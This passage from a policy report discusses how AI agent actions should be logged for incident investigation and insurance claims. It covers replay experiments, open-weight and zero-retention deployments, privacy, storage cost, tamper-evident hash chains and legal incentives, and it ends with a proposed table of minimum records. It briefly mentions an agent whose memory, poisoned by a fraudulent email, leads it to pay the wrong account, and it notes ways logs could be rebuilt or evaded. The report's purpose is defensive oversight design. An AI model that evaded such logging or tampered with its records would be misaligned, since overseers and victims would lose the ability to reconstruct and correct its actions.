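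An inexact replay can still be useful as an experiment. Suppose the agent pays the wrong account in 40 of 100 runs when the fraudulent email's details are in its memory, and in none of 100 runs when they are not. This is strong evidence that the details can cause the mistake. The investigator still needs the log to show that the details were in the agent's memory in March.

### Models and customers that developers can't log

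The developer of an open-weight model has no log of what happens when someone runs the model on a private machine. Only the person or company running the model can keep one. A criminal is unlikely to do so, and without a log, investigators have to rely on the victim's records.

The name of an open-weight model is also weak evidence of what was running, because anyone can modify the weights. A deployer should therefore record a hash of the model's files, which is a short code calculated from their contents that will almost certainly change if anyone alters them. One advantage of open-weight models is that investigators can still run a retired version if anyone has kept a copy.

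Sidhu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's policy as including watermarking its models' outputs. A watermark might help identify a model without a log, but someone who controls the weights may be able to remove the watermark.

Some customers of closed models present a similar problem. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered agreements to approved customers under which the companies did not store inputs and outputs by default. A hospital or law firm may have good reason to want this. But if the customer doesn't keep its own log either, nobody can examine the text after an incident. Ezell and colleagues suggest strict limits on who qualifies, mainly to reduce misuse.

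It may be better to let these customers keep the only copy of the text. The provider could store the time, account, model version and a hash of each exchange. If the customer later produced the text as evidence, the provider could check it against the hash. A customer could still destroy its copy, so an insurer might make keeping it a condition of cover.

### Privacy, cost, tampering and lawsuits

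Privacy is the strongest objection to keeping full logs. People tell chatbots about their health, their families and their employers, and a stolen archive of those conversations could do more harm than many of the incidents it might help investigators explain. Replacing names with codes helps only partly. Research cited by Sidhu and colleagues shows that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from coded data.

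This objection is weaker for logs from an agent that pays invoices than for conversations with a mental health chatbot. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for a short period by default, keeping them longer after an incident, and setting a longer period from the start for riskier tasks, such as financial decisions. A company also doesn't have to disclose everything it stores. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence a company should keep from the smaller amount it should report.

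*Storage cost* depends on what the log stores at each step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps per task, and each step adds 20 kilobytes of text. If the log stores only the added text, it takes 1 megabyte per task. If it stores the model's full input every time, it takes about 25 megabytes, because each input repeats all the earlier ones. A million tasks a year would produce 1 terabyte of logs the first way and about 25 terabytes the second. At $25 per terabyte per month, holding a full year of logs would cost $25 a month the first way and about $640 a month the second.

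Either amount is small for a company whose agent moves large sums, though screenshots would add to it. The cost is harder to justify for a free chatbot with billions of messages. Protecting and searching the logs may cost more than storing them, but the same records can help prevent losses. In tests on 1,000 real coding tasks, Xu and colleagues used the agent's actions so far to decide when to call for a review. This cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, though the tests again used no real claims data.

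Engineers can reduce log tampering but not eliminate it. They can deny the agent permission to edit its log and include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone with full control could still rebuild the whole chain undetected unless the company regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider. This method reveals later changes but can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, and an attacker who knows what the log records may find a way to act without being recorded.

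Legal risk gives companies a reason to keep fewer records, as it does after cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues want governments to change the rules on what courts can make companies hand over, so that firms don't gain by hiding or destroying data. A reasonable version would let companies withhold their own analysis of an incident, which they might otherwise never write, but not the original logs. Without the logs, victims would have little chance of proving what happened.

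Logs can also protect a company. Trout and colleagues warn that without them, a claims adjuster has little more than the policyholder's own account. But they also advise excluding losses that start in the underlying model, so a policyholder whose log proves that the model was at fault could lose its cover and may prefer to have no log. Insurers that use this exclusion should require logs before they sell the policy, and state what happens if the logs are missing. Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify a full investigation, but nobody knows in advance which claims those will be.

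Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause an incident just to force the victim to report it and reveal trade secrets. Companies can limit this risk by keeping the full log themselves and showing it only to an investigator bound by confidentiality.

### A minimum set of records

The following set of records is this report's own synthesis. It is meant for agents that can take hard-to-reverse actions, such as making payments or deleting data, and for systems that give high-stakes advice. The retention periods are judgments, not legal requirements, and data protection law may require shorter ones.

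| Record | Who keeps it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, or a hash of the files for an open-weight model | Deployer, with the developer keeping a matching record for closed models | Five years |
| System prompt, settings and tool versions, with the date of each change | Deployer and vendor | Five years |
| Permissions, the identity the agent used, and who delegated or approved each action | Deployer | Five years |
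| Full trajectory, including inputs, tool calls and results, memory changes and outputs | Deployer, or the vendor on its behalf | One year, or until an open case ends |
| Number of tasks and of hard-to-reverse actions, by version | Deployer and vendor | Five years |
| Hashes that reveal changes to the log | Someone outside the deployer's control | As long as the log |
| A working copy of each retired closed model | Developer | At least one year after its last use by a customer |

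The trajectory has the shortest retention period because it contains the most private information. Keeping it for one year would have preserved both the January email and the March payment until October. The records kept for five years contain much less personal detail and would still be useful if a lawsuit or a pattern of losses emerged later.

A business that uses a chatbot only to rewrite emails would not need any of these records. For agents in between, such as one that answers customers' questions but can't issue refunds, the deployer would in most cases need to record only the version, settings and number of conversations, and keep the text for about 30 days. If a customer complains within that time, the deployer should save the conversation before the software deletes it.
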